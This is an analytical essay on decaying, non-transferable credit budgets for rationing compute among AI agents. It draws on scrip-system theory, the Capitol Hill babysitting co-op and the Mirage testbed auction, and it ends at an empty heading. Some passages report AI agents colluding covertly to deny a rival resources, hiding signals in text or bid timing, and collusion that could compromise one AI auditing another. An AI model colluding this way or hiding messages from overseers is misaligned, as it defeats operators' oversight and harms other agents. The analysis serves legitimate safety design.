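# Decaying, non-transferable budgets as a control on hoarding and collusion among AI agents

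## What an expiring, non-transferable budget is meant to stop

An expiring, non-transferable budget rations shared resources among AI agents, which are programs that use AI models to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The operator gives each agent an allowance of artificial credits to spend on computing time or other scarce resources. Unspent credits lose value over time, which discourages agents from stockpiling them. Agents also cannot transfer credits to one another, which makes it harder for groups to pool them.

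Suppose three agents, A, B and C, share a computing cluster and each receives 10 credits a week. The operator auctions the cluster's time in seven one-day blocks. Agents bid in whole credits, and the highest bidder for a block pays what it bid. For now, credits don't expire and agents can transfer them. Agent A buys nothing for twelve weeks and enters the thirteenth with 130 credits, while B and C have spent their credits each week and have only 10 each. A can now bid 11 on every block and win the whole week for 77 credits, leaving B and C with no cluster time.

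Or suppose that A has saved nothing, and that B and C have a secret agreement. B gives C one credit, C bids 11 for the day A most needs, and A cannot match it. Alliances like this have formed in simulations. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents queuing for one GPU. When moving another agent up the queue was free, two of them tended to ally, use up the cheap hours and leave the third with its job unfinished.

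Agents that share a pool of credits, instead of having individual budgets, can use it up too quickly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an organisation that gives a team of agents one pool of credits for a software service and resets it every day. No agent has a reason to hold back, so the pool runs out well before the reset and every task stalls, including those of agents that used the service modestly. The daily reset doesn't prevent this because no individual agent owns the credits. The report's remedies include quotas and prices, and an individual budget partly serves as both.

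### Hoarding and sensible saving

Hoarding means holding more credits or resources than an agent's task could require. If A has a training run that needs the cluster for seven days without a break, saving for twelve weeks is sensible, and probably the only dependable plan for an agent on 10 credits a week. The same 130 credits are a hoard if A's work never needs more than a day at a time. The ledger shows the same balance in both cases, so an operator can't identify hoarding from the balance alone.

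*Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) makes a similar distinction between saving and hoarding. Couples in a babysitting co-operative who set coupons aside for an evening out are saving. The paper calls participants "hoarders" if they value the currency for its own sake and accumulate it "far beyond what is actually useful". Its evidence that such people exist is anecdotal but rather telling. Contributors to SETI@home, a project that used volunteers' computers for scientific work, went to great lengths to climb its rankings, and some even returned fake results.

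Many cases fall between sensible saving and hoarding. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024), a study of learning in repeated auctions with artificial currency, notes that bidders spend without knowing exactly how much they will value later resources. An agent in that position has good reason to save some of its budget, and no formula gives the exact point at which saving becomes hoarding.

Agents can also hoard the resource itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the low-stakes example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. On the cluster, A could buy days it does not need and let the machines sit idle. Decay applies only to credits, so it does not prevent this kind of hoarding. It may even encourage it, since an agent whose credits are about to lapse loses nothing by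 spending them on a reservation it will probably not use.

### Pooling, collusion and useful cooperation

Pooling means combining the purchasing power of several budgets, openly or covertly. Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents involved at the expense of the operator or other agents. B and C do both when they outbid A with a borrowed credit, but either can happen without the other. An operator may be happy for two agents on the same project to share a budget. B and C could also collude without pooling by agreeing never to bid for the same day, so that each spends fewer credits and has more left to bid against A.

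Whether pooling does harm depends on how the operator sets prices. In the systems that Kash and colleagues model, where the price is fixed and agents earn currency by working for one another, pooling is almost entirely good, and outsiders tend to gain too. In the cluster auction, by contrast, C's 11 credits displace A's 10, and A loses out. Agents can also pool without an official lending facility. *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks* (2007) points out that colluders can move the money through a "fake" transaction, in which only the payment changes hands.

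Useful cooperation can look much like collusion from outside. Say B and C both need a cleaned copy of the same dataset. B prepares it and gives C the result, which saves the cluster a day of duplicate work. B and C both gain from coordinating, but A and the operator gain too, whereas collusion would leave them worse off.

Secrecy is not a dependable test for collusion, although Hammond and colleagues observe that the term generally refers to secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of collusion. In explicit collusion, agents discuss their strategy openly. In steganographic collusion, they hide signals in innocent-looking text or in the size and timing of bids. In tacit collusion, they settle into a joint strategy merely by watching each other's actions, so there is no secret message to find.

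Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, call the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation the "boundary problem". They warn that heavy penalties can deter agents from cooperation the system needs, and contrast penalties with market design, which changes the rules in advance so that collusion is hard to set up. A transfer ban is a form of market design. Because it applies regardless of motive, the operator doesn't have to judge why agents want to transfer budget, but the ban also blocks harmless loans.

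### Two separate controls

Decay removes a fixed share of every unspent balance in each period. At a decay rate (d) of 10% a week, 100 credits become 90 after one week and 81 after two. Older writing on money calls a regular charge on holding it demurrage. Expiry removes a credit's whole value at a fixed date or age. The transfer ban lets agents spend credits only with the issuer and does not affect the credits' value over time.

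An operator can adopt either rule without the other. The table shows the thirteenth week on the cluster under each combination. It represents decay as expiry at the end of every week because that makes the arithmetic simplest. B and C have no savings.

| Rules in force | A's balance after saving for twelve weeks | Highest bid C can make with B's help |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 130 | 20 |
| Weekly expiry only | 10 | 20 |
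| Transfer ban only | 130 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Either rule can be used without the other, but each is weaker alone than the table suggests. If agents can still transfer credits that expire, A can lend this week's 10 to B and get 10 fresh ones back in the week it wants them, so its savings survive as a debt. If credits are non-transferable but never expire, B and C can each build up a large balance and take turns outbidding A, without passing any credits between them.

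The arrangement in the bottom row also has a drawback, because an agent that never holds more than 10 credits cannot guarantee itself seven days in a row, however badly its task needs them.

### Three kinds of currency

Writers on this subject use "artificial currency" and "scrip" loosely. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), for instance, treats them as one class of mechanism. But where a currency comes from and where it can go matter a good deal for expiry and non-transferability.

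Some currencies are useful only for paying the issuer. Cai, Li and Wu (2026), in *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling*, study budgets of this type, which are "worthless outside the mechanism". Business schools give students points to bid for places on popular courses, and Feeding America, a network of American food banks, auctions truckloads of donated food for "shares". The cluster credits work the same way. Participants spend them with the issuer and have no legitimate need to pay anyone else, so a transfer ban removes nothing the system needs.

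In a scrip system, participants earn the currency from one another. In the model of Kash and colleagues, an agent that wants a file pays one unit to the agent that supplies it. A ban on transfers would end such a system, since it exists so that participants can pay one another. The currency could still decay, but that would change how willing participants are to work for it.

*Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), considers special currencies for AI agents that their holders might exchange for ordinary money, for example to secure a computing budget. It describes an agent economy as "permeable" to the extent that events inside and outside it affect each other. Convertibility defeats much of the purpose of a budget, because an agent with outside funds can top up its allowance, and one facing decay can sell its balance for money that keeps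 its value. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user the same starting amount of currency so that their agents can bid for computing power on equal terms, but the terms stay equal only while nobody can buy more currency.

In the sense that matters for these controls, credits therefore cannot be converted into money. The term "non-transferability" can also mislead. Tomašev and colleagues, discussing local community currencies, use it to mean that holders cannot exchange one currency for another. A coupon could meet that condition and still pass from one holder to another, which a transfer ban forbids.

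### Mechanisms and non-transferable utility

Economists call the operator's auction a mechanism, meaning a rule that uses participants' reports or bids to decide who gets what and at what price. Queues and lotteries are also mechanisms. The designer chooses the rule assuming that each participant will report or bid whatever serves it best.

Money makes the designer's work easier because it can compensate a participant who gives way. In the standard notation, participant *i* has utility *v<sub>i</sub>* + *y<sub>i</sub>*, where *v<sub>i</sub>* is the value of what it gets and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the payment it receives, negative if it pays. The payments add up to zero. Utility is then transferable, meaning that a unit of *y* counts the same for everyone, and the designer can add up the values and aim for the largest total.

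*Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) defines non-transferable utility as the same model with every *y<sub>i</sub>* equal to zero. Multiplying any participant's utility by a positive constant then leaves the situation unchanged. For example, if Monday on the cluster is worth 8 to B and 3 to A, multiplying all of A's values by 100 makes Monday worth 300 to A but changes none of A's choices. The model therefore can't be used to determine which of them wants Monday more.

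Honesty is also hard to secure without payments. The classic obstacle is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which *To Spend or to Gain* cites as the origin of much of the research. The theorem shows that if at least three outcomes can occur and participants may rank them in any order, any deterministic rule under which nobody ever gains by lying must let one participant dictate the result.

Artificial currency is a practical way to recover some of the information. A credit that A spends on Monday is not there for Thursday, so A's bids reveal which days it cares about most. Cai and colleagues note that such bids show the relative strength of a participant's preferences across goods, but not their overall level. The designer fixes the budget before the participant learns its values, and the budget does not grow in a week when the stakes are high. One remedy is for an agent to save credits in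 quiet weeks and spend them in an urgent one. Decay weakens this remedy for every agent whose needs vary, a less obvious drawback than the loss of the seven-day training run.

Making credits non-transferable does not by itself stop agents from transferring utility to each other. If agent B runs part of agent C's job during a block B bought for itself, B has passed value to C, but the ledger records an ordinary purchase.

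### Why an operator might worry

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures into three groups. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, even though some of them could have done better without leaving the rest worse off. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between agents that are supposed to compete in a market.

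Hoarding usually counts as conflict, and covert pooling against A as collusion. Budget rules do little to prevent miscoordination. If the agents share a goal and Sunday's block goes unsold because each expected another to bid, changing how long credits last will not help.

The division matters because the three problems may change differently as AI systems become more capable. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. They think conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' own objectives are at odds with the result the operator wants. The cluster also has some of the conditions that Idowu and colleagues list as helping collusion in human markets. Its three agents are a small group, they deal with each other repeatedly at a weekly auction, and they can observe each other's behaviour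 through the published results.

Collusion over computing time may also weaken safety checks. Many AI safety proposals have one system check another, and they depend on the two not cooperating. If the operator has assigned B to audit C's work, collusion between them over computing time is a reason to doubt the audit.

The operator needs to know which of these harms decay and the transfer ban each block, how much each rule hinders agents that were behaving well, and how the other agents can get around it.

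## How much currency a closed system needs, and when it fails

Decay removes credits from a system, so an operator should know how many credits the system needs before adopting decay. Most of the theory on this question concerns scrip systems, and its standard example is a babysitting club in Washington.

### The Capitol Hill babysitting co-op

The club's members were parents who worked on Capitol Hill. They looked after each other's children and paid in coupons, each worth half an hour of sitting. *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis* (Sweeney and Sweeney, 1977), written by two members, describes what went wrong. The economist Paul Krugman later made the story famous in two books and a Slate article.

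In the mid-1970s the co-op ran short of coupons. Couples who wanted a reserve for future evenings went out less and looked for more babysitting work. But a couple could earn coupons only when another couple went out, so the more they all tried to save, the less work there was for anyone. The co-op tried ordering couples to go out at least once every six months. *The Capitol Hill Babysitting Coop* (Cavanaugh, 2008) reports that this rule failed and that the organisers then issued more coupons. This worked very well at first, because couples with a comfortable reserve were happy to go out, which gave others a chance to earn.

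Eventually there were too many coupons. Most couples had all they expected to need and saw no reason to spend an evening minding someone else's children, so anyone who wanted to go out had trouble finding a sitter. Distillations, a history magazine, calls the first phase a "classic liquidity crisis" and the second an "inflationary crisis". But prices never rose, because the co-op's constitution pegged them at one coupon per half-hour, according to the original article as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The baby sitting co-op story, examined in light of the original source* (2011). Without the peg, couples could have offered more coupons until somebody agreed to sit.

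The same post attributes the original shortage to "contractionary fiscal policy", meaning that the administration took in more coupons than it paid out. If that is right, the administration started the shortage and hoarding made it worse. An operator who introduces decay without replacing the lost credits would shrink the supply in much the same way.

### A model of the co-op

Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems*, turn the story into a game played in rounds. With identical agents, each round goes as follows:

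1. Chance picks one agent, which wants a service such as a file or a computation.
2. If that agent has no credits, the round ends and it goes without.
3. Each of the other agents is able to do the job with probability β. Those that are able decide whether to volunteer.
4. The system picks one volunteer at random. The requester gains a benefit γ and pays one credit. The worker bears a cost α, smaller than γ, and receives the credit.

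Credits are useful only for buying service, and their total number is fixed. Agents prefer benefits sooner, so a benefit *t* rounds away counts for δ<sup>*t*</sup> of its full value, where δ is slightly below 1.

An agent deciding whether to volunteer compares the cost of working now with the benefit of having one more credit later. The extra credit makes no difference until the agent would otherwise have run out, because until then it can pay from the balance it already has. If *J* is the number of rounds before that happens, working is worthwhile as long as

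α ≤ γ · E[δ<sup>*J*</sup>],

where E denotes the average over the agent's uncertain future. A larger balance takes longer to run down, so the right-hand side shrinks as the balance grows. At some balance *k* it falls below α. The agent's best plan is therefore to volunteer while it holds fewer than *k* credits and to stop when it reaches *k*.

This reasoning assumes that the agent's chances of earning and spending stay the same. They nearly do in a large system where everyone else uses a threshold, because one agent's choices barely affect the whole. Kash and colleagues prove that if the population is large enough and the agents are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which every agent uses a threshold above zero and none can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to any other strategy.

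Thresholds also reinforce each other. If other agents raise theirs, more of them compete for each job and fewer have credits to spend. Credits become harder to earn, so it makes sense for each agent to hold more. This can produce several equilibria. One is always at *k* = 0, because earning credits is pointless if nobody else will work for them. Kash and colleagues plot a hypothetical case in which the others are at 5 and 10. Agents would be better off at 5, where fewer of them have empty balances, but that equilibrium is unstable, so a small disturbance sends the thresholds to 0 or 10.

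### How credits spread among agents

Even identical agents end up with different balances, because by chance some need service several times in a row and others get work. In the long run, every possible way of distributing the credits among identical agents is equally likely, provided no agent holds more than *k*. Some patterns can arise in many more ways than others. For example, two credits among 1,000 agents can be held by two different agents in 499,500 ways, but by a single agent in only 1,000.

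When there are many agents, the pattern that can come about in the most ways dominates. Kash and colleagues show that the share of agents holding *i* credits is then

λ<sup>*i*</sup> / (1 + λ + λ<sup>2</sup> + … + λ<sup>*k*</sup>).

This is a truncated geometric distribution. Each share is λ times the one before, and the sequence stops at *k*. The value of λ is whatever makes the average balance equal the supply of credits per agent. Simulations by the same researchers suggest that this distribution appears quickly. They started 1,000 agents at an extreme, each holding either nothing or 5 credits, and the balances came very close to the predicted distribution after about three rounds per agent.

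The table applies the formula to identical agents with *k* fixed at 4. The values of λ are about 0.57, 1 and 1.76.

| Credits held | Average of 1 per agent | Average of 2 per agent | Average of 3 per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cannot buy) | 46% | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| 2 | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 3 | 8% | 20% | 26% |
| 4 (will not work) | 5% | 20% | 46% |

When agents hold an average of one credit each, nearly half have nothing to spend, so nearly half of all requests fail even though almost all agents are willing to work.

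### Why the best supply lies just below a crash

A request succeeds if the requester has a credit and somebody volunteers. Large systems rarely lack volunteers. Even if each agent can do only 1% of jobs, 1,000 willing agents will cover more than 99.99% of them. The expected gain per round is therefore close to (1 − ζ)(γ − α), where ζ is the share of agents with no credits. In the table, ζ is 46% with one credit per agent, 20% with two and 5% with three, so agents get 54%, 80% and 95% of the greatest possible benefit. The second credit per agent adds 26 percentage points and the third adds 15.

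If *k* stayed fixed at 4, an average of 4 credits would leave every agent at its threshold and nobody willing to work. In practice the system fails at a lower average, because *k* falls as the supply grows. With more credits in circulation, more requesters can pay and fewer agents compete for the work, so credits become easier to earn and agents lower their thresholds. As long as some threshold above zero remains an equilibrium, the extra credits still do more good than harm. Beyond a critical supply, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody works, which Kash and colleagues call a monetary crash.

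The crash is sudden. In one numerical example from Kash and colleagues, with 10,000 agents and a disutility of working equal to 8% of the benefit, welfare keeps improving until the supply reaches somewhere between 10.25 and 10.5 credits per agent, and then the system stops. They advise designers to keep adding money until the system is about to crash. I would be more cautious than that, as they are elsewhere in the paper. Slightly too little money makes a few requests fail, but slightly too much makes all of them fail, and the critical point moves when agents behave differently. If a fifth of the agents each create one duplicate account, the example crashes at 9.5 credits, which was close to the best supply without the duplicates. Collusion can have a similar effect.

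How well a closed system works depends on the supply of credits per agent relative to the price. *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria* points out that doubling the price from one credit to two has the same effect as halving every balance. An operator can therefore let newcomers join with no credits and lower the price as the population grows, instead of issuing more credits. Because newcomers receive no starting grant, agents have no incentive to leave and rejoin to collect one. The same paper's preliminary calculations suggest that more patient agents need a larger supply.

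An operator can also look for the critical point without crossing it, because it can infer agents' thresholds from their balances. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the shares in the formula lie on a straight line that ends at *k*. If some agents find work more burdensome and stop earlier, the line breaks at their lower threshold. In an example from Kash and colleagues, one group stops at 13 credits and the other at 20, and the line visibly breaks at 13. Observing balances repeatedly as the population changes helps the operator estimate how burdensome the agents find work and how patient they are.

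### Steering work to agents with few credits

The model picks volunteers at random, but an operator could favour those with the fewest credits. Kash and colleagues expect this to leave fewer agents with empty balances. They also warn that it could cause a crash, since an agent that can count on finding work has less reason to save.

*When do token systems stabilize?* (Sentenac, Yang and Yu, 2026) studies a strict version of the rule, in which the available agent with the lowest balance always gets the job. The agents in its model can go into debt and do not choose whether to work, so the results cover the stability of balances but not incentives. Earlier research had shown that when all agents are equally likely to request service and to be available, balances drift apart if each request has one candidate but remain stable if it has two.

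Balances can become unstable when agents can serve only some of the others. Suppose four outer agents can deal only with a central one or serve themselves, and each request draws two candidates. The outer agents make 80% of the requests, but at least one of them is a candidate in only 79.2% of rounds, so their combined balance falls without limit. No rule for choosing between the candidates can prevent this. With three outer agents, the system is stable. Sentenac and colleagues prove that if any such rule can stabilise balances, choosing the candidate with the fewest tokens also does.

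### Hoarders and altruists

Kash and colleagues model a hoarder as an agent that always volunteers, however many credits it has. Unlike agent A in the cluster auction, it cannot outbid anyone, because the price is fixed. It does harm by taking credits out of circulation, which has the same effect as cutting the supply. The other agents find credits harder to earn, raise their thresholds and run out more often. The remedy is to issue more credits.

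Hoarders also prevent a system from crashing completely, because a crash happens when nobody will work for a credit, and a hoarder always will. Taken literally, this means the operator should keep adding credits forever. Kash and colleagues regard that as unrealistic, since people would probably lose interest in hoarding something so plentiful.

AI agents can slow circulation even when they have no taste for hoarding. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 language-model agents in a simulated Nepalese town and gave 20 of them, chosen at random, 5,000 rupees each. After 311 simulated hours, those 20 still held 96.7% of the money. The researchers estimate that the agents spent 3–4% of the windfall, compared with 20–50% for human households. Agents also changed only about 0.3% of menu prices, even when tourist demand rose sharply, which makes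 the scrip model's fixed prices seem more realistic. But the simulation covered only thirteen days, and other results changed when the researchers swapped the language model, so other agents may save much less.

Altruists, the opposite of hoarders, work for anyone, including agents that cannot pay, so they have much the same effect as extra credits. A few altruists make everyone else better off. As their number grows, the other agents need credits less often and lower their thresholds, until those agents stop working altogether. Suppose that each agent can do 1% of jobs, makes one request a day, loses a tenth as much by doing a job as the requester gains, and discounts the future by about 5% a year. Then about 1,150 altruists are enough to make never volunteering the best strategy for everyone else, however large the system is.

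After such a crash, the altruists still provide some service, though the other agents may be worse off than if there had been no altruists. Gnutella, an early file-sharing network with no currency, had a similar imbalance. Almost 70% of its users shared no files, and 1% of the hosts supplied nearly half the responses. An AI agent trained to help whoever asks would count as an altruist, so an operator with many such agents should issue fewer credits.

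### What decay would add

Credits in this model never decay. The effects described here are therefore inferences from its logic, and Kash and colleagues do not prove them.

Decay would drain the supply of credits. In the example with an average of 3 credits per agent, decay of 10% a week would cut the average to just under 2 in four weeks if no new credits were issued. If *k* stayed at 4, the share of agents unable to buy would rise from 5% to 20%. To prevent this, the operator would have to issue 0.3 credits per agent every week. Dividing the new credits equally would help agents that have run out and put a hoarder's lost credits back into circulation, but free credits also weaken the incentive to work, much as altruists do. Issuing them as a bonus for completed jobs would preserve that incentive but give less to agents that rarely get work.

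Decay would also usually lower the number of credits at which agents stop working, because an extra credit loses value before it is spent. For example, an agent might buy one service a week, discount benefits by 5% a week and give up 0.3 units of benefit to earn a credit, which buys a service worth 1 unit. For simplicity, this example assumes that the agent has no later chance to earn and can buy part of a service with part of a credit. It would work until it held 23 credits without decay, but only about 11 if credits decayed by 10% a week.

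There is an exception because the rest of the balance also decays, so the agent runs out sooner and needs the extra credit earlier. If work costs only 0.05 and the decay rate is 2%, this second effect is larger, and the threshold rises from 58 credits to about 64. An operator who wants to discourage saving would probably choose a faster rate.

Lower thresholds should also lower the crash point. An operator that introduces decay and replaces every lost credit could therefore cause a crash at a supply that used to be safe.

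### Budgets without an earning circuit

Unlike the co-op's coupons, credits on the computing cluster are not earned by working for other agents, so one agent's spending is never another's income. An agent therefore cannot cause a recession by saving, and a glut of credits cannot make agents refuse to work, because they do not work for credits.

The supply of credits still matters if the operator fixes the price. Each of the three agents gets 10 credits a week. At 5 credits a day, each can afford two days, so one of the seven days goes unused. At 3 credits a day, each can afford three, so together they can claim nine days when only seven are available. In an auction, bids adjust to the supply, so doubling every balance and every bid leaves each agent with the same days.

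While A saves by sitting out the auction, B and C can buy its share of the cluster cheaply. They are worse off only when A returns to spend its savings.

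## How decay limits what an agent can save

Suppose that in each period the operator removes a fraction *d* of every unspent balance and then pays every agent an income of *y* credits. An agent that buys nothing turns a balance of *B* into

(1 − *d*)*B* + *y*.

An idle agent's balance, *B*, grows as long as its income, *y*, is larger than the loss to decay, *dB*. The two are equal when *B* = *y*/*d*, so the agent's savings rise towards that limit. On the computing cluster, where each agent receives 10 credits a week, decay of 10% a week caps savings at 100 credits.

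After *n* payments, an agent that began with nothing holds

(*y*/*d*) × (1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>).

With 10% decay, agent A has about 75 credits in the thirteenth week, compared with 130 without decay. It needs 77 to outbid B and C on all seven days, and it reaches that amount a week later. Decay of 10% therefore only postpones A's takeover of the cluster from the eighth week to the fourteenth. To prevent the takeover, the operator has to bring the cap on A's savings below 77, which takes a decay rate of at least 13%.

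The half-life is the time a balance takes to halve with no income or spending. It is ln 2 / −ln(1 − *d*) periods, or about 6.6 weeks at 10% a week. Savings approach the cap at the same speed, so an agent that starts from zero reaches half the cap after one half-life and three quarters after two.

Decay caps an agent's savings at 1/*d* periods of income, where *d* is the decay rate. In an auction, the operator can't increase what those savings will buy by raising every agent's income, because bids rise too. The decay rate alone therefore determines both how much buying power an agent can save and how quickly its savings shrink.

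### Expiry and taxes on large balances

Expiry at a fixed age also produces a cap. If credits last for *L* periods, an idle agent can hold at most its last *L* payments, or *L* × *y* credits. A life of ten weeks gives the same cap of 100 credits as 10% decay. After ten weeks, though, an idle agent has all 100 credits under expiry and only 65 under decay, because expiring credits keep their full value until they expire.

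The operator can also tax only the part of a balance above a baseline *b*. The tax then equals income when the excess reaches *y*/*d*, so the cap is *b* + *y*/*d*. The table compares the three rules on the cluster, with a decay or tax rate of 10%, a credit life of ten weeks and a baseline of 50.

| Rule | Cap | A's balance in week 13 | What a credit loses while A saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional decay | 100 | 75 | 10% every week |
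| Expiry at ten weeks | 100 | 100 | Nothing for ten weeks, then everything |
| Tax above a baseline of 50 | 150 | 107 | Nothing below 50, 10% a week above it |

A baseline protects ordinary saving, which is attractive if most agents keep a modest reserve for busy weeks, but it requires a harsher tax on larger balances. To keep A below 77 credits with a baseline of 50, the operator would have to take about 38% of the excess every week instead of 13% of the whole balance. Expiry is the easiest rule to explain, but it encourages agents to rush to spend credits just before they lapse.

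### When saving is still worthwhile

A credit kept for *k* periods shrinks to (1 − *d*)<sup>*k*</sup> of a credit. If prices stay the same, saving it makes sense only when the later use is worth at least

1/(1 − *d*)<sup>*k*</sup>

times as much, per credit spent, as the best use today.

One real system used a decay rate of 5% every four hours. At that rate, the cap is 20*y*, or a little over three days' income, and the half-life is about 54 hours. About 40% of a credit is left after three days (18 periods), so saving it for a use three days away makes sense only if that use is worth at least about 2.5 times as much as one today. The factor is 1.4 for a use one day away and 8.6 for one a week away.

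If the price of computing time doubles over those three days, the later use must be worth five times as much to justify saving. If prices fall as fast as credits decay, the saved credits still buy the same amount of computing time.

An agent can also avoid decay by buying early. If the operator sells Friday's computing time on Tuesday, an agent can buy it then and hold a reservation, which doesn't shrink. The limit on saving then matters only for needs that the agent can't foresee or that fall after the last date on sale.

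### Jobs that cost more than the cap

An agent acting alone can never afford a job that costs *y*/*d* or more, however long it waits. Jobs just below the cap are also very expensive in practice, because most of the agent's income goes to replacing what has decayed. These are the waiting times on the cluster for an agent that spends nothing else:

| Price of the job | Weeks of saving without decay | Weeks of saving at 10% decay |
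|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 7 |
| 77 | 8 | 14 |
| 90 | 9 | 22 |
| 99 | 10 | 44 |
| 100 | 10 | Never |

To buy the 90-credit job, the agent has to forgo 220 credits' worth of other computing time.

A cap low enough to stop A's takeover also rules out the seven-day training run, since both take 77 credits. The operator could let agents reserve a long run in instalments, using each week's credits before they decay. It would then have to check that the run was genuine, since a hoarder could reserve resources the same way. Without an arrangement like this, the cap gives agents with large jobs a new reason to pool their budgets.

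### Where the lost credits go

The operator can destroy decayed credits or put them back into circulation. Destroying them without issuing new ones shrinks the supply, so at fixed prices agents can buy less. In an auction, decay may have almost no effect on what agents can buy, because bids fall along with balances, and a saver loses buying power only relative to agents that receive fresh credits.

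Agents receive those fresh credits as a steady income. The cluster's operator issues 30 credits a week in total, so with 10% weekly decay the supply can't exceed 300, even if nobody buys anything.

Recycling keeps the supply constant. The operator collects the decayed credits and divides them among the agents in fixed shares. If there are *M* credits in all and agent *i* is entitled to a share *s<sub>i</sub>*, its idle balance goes from *B<sub>i</sub>* to

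(1 − *d*)*B<sub>i</sub>* + *d* *s<sub>i</sub>* *M*.

If nobody spends anything, an agent's balance stays the same only when it equals *s<sub>i</sub>M*, the agent's fixed share of the total. Any other balance moves towards that level, and the gap closes by a fraction *d* each period. Suppose A has 24 credits, B and C have 3 each, and all three have equal shares. At 10% decay per week, they have 22.6, 3.7 and 3.7 credits after one week, and all three balances approach 10 over time.

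Recycling also returns some of the decayed credits to the agent that lost them. A gets back a third of the credits it loses to decay, so an extra credit in its account loses a net 6.7% a week. With hundreds of agents, the returned share is negligible.

### Mirage, a currency with a savings tax

Intel's research laboratory in Berkeley used recycled decay to ration a testbed of 148 wireless sensor nodes, small computers fixed to the laboratory's ceiling. Researchers elsewhere could use the testbed free of charge, and demand was heavy before conference deadlines. *Mirage* (Chun, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) describes the auction that allocated the nodes. A research project could bid, for example, for any 64 nodes for four hours at some point in the next day. The auction cleared every hour, sold time up to three days ahead and favoured the bids that offered most per node-hour. Winners paid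 what they had bid, in a virtual currency.

Mirage started on 9 December 2004. Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues (2005) report in *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* that by early April, 18 projects had registered and 11 had used the testbed. Projects had submitted 322 bids and received 312,148 node-hours. The amounts bid per node-hour varied by a factor of about 10,000, and median prices rose exponentially before conference deadlines. Chun and colleagues report that four projects took more than 75% of the node-hours.

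Each project's account began at a baseline of 1,000 credits for outside projects and 2,000 for the two run by the laboratory's own staff. The bank returned the auction's takings to all the accounts in proportion to their baselines. A project that did not bid during a busy week collected part of what the others spent and could use it later.

The designers didn't want this reward to last forever. They had seen on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of shared research machines, that a few users do most of the computing while many stay idle for long periods. In Mirage, the idle projects would have accumulated most of the currency and left the busy ones almost nothing to bid with, even when nodes were plentiful. The bank therefore charged a savings tax of 5% every four hours on accounts above their baselines and distributed the proceeds the same way as the auction's revenue.

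*Online Mechanism and Virtual Currency Design for Distributed Systems* (Ng, 2011) and *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments* (AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2008) both put the decay rate at 5% of an account's "savings", which could mean the whole balance or only the excess over the baseline. Both also report the designers' target, which was for an empty account to regain half its balance within a few days and all of it within a week.

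That target fits a tax on the whole balance much better. The 18 baselines added up to about 20,000 credits, so an outside project was entitled to 5% of the proceeds. Suppose that one such project has spent its 1,000 credits, that they are now spread across the other accounts, and that nobody is bidding:

- **Whole balance:** The tax raises about 1,000 credits every four hours, and the empty account receives 50 of them. It regains half its baseline in under two days and the rest in about three and a half.
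- **Excess only:** The tax raises just 50 credits, and the empty account receives 2.5. It needs about 46 days to regain half its baseline.

Auction revenue also refilled accounts, so the calculation doesn't settle whether the tax fell on the whole balance. If it did, outside projects slightly above the baseline had an odd incentive to spend a little before the next collection, because a project with 1,001 credits would pay 50 while one with 999 would pay nothing.

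Projects could also avoid the tax by booking ahead. Mirage collected payment when a bid won, so a project that knew it would need nodes in three days could buy them immediately instead of losing about 60% of its credits while it waited.

### How users gamed the auction

Ng and colleagues identified four ways users manipulated Mirage. The savings tax stopped none of them, because they all depended on how users bid and did not require a large balance.

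At first, users could see each other's bids. Some offered far less than the nodes were worth to them when they saw little competition, and one often bid just 1 or 2 credits. Others watched the auction and kept adjusting their bids to stay narrowly ahead. Most users bid once and logged out, so they could lose to somebody with a less important experiment and more time to spare, even though the project that valued the nodes most could in theory always respond and win.

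A third tactic took advantage of the three-day limit on advance sales. Before a deadline, projects had often booked all 72 hours on sale, and each auction added only one new hour. Someone who wanted 32 consecutive hours had to wait for 32 new hours to open up, so a rival asking for 16 could win first, whatever the two had bid. Users asked for shorter and shorter blocks, until winning bids were for just two hours.

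In late March 2005, the operators hid current bids and extended the window to 104 hours, but still required every booking to start within the first 72. Short and long bids became eligible at the same time. The new rules removed the advantage of short blocks and made the first two tactics much harder.

Within days, a user found a fourth tactic, which Ng and colleagues call the "auction sandwich attack". A rival had bid 1,590 credits for all 97 nodes of one type for 32 hours, or 0.51 per node-hour. The user bid 130 for 40 of those nodes for four hours, or 0.81 per node-hour. The auction ranked this bid higher and accepted it first. The rival's bid needed all 97 nodes, so it no longer fitted. The user then got the other 57 with bids of 5 and 1. The user paid 136 credits for the 97 nodes, an average of 0.35 per node-hour, well below the rival's 0.51.

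A saver would have needed a large reserve to outbid the 1,590-credit offer openly. This user beat that offer with 136 credits, less than a seventh of an outside project's baseline. Limiting savings therefore protects little if the auction's rules let a bidder with a small budget beat one with a large budget.

AuYoung and colleagues ran a similar auction, Bellagio, on PlanetLab in 2005. It sold extra processor time to people who already had a free share, and it received only 23 bids before it closed that summer. A budget has little influence on users who can get what they need without spending it.

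### What the evidence says about tax rates

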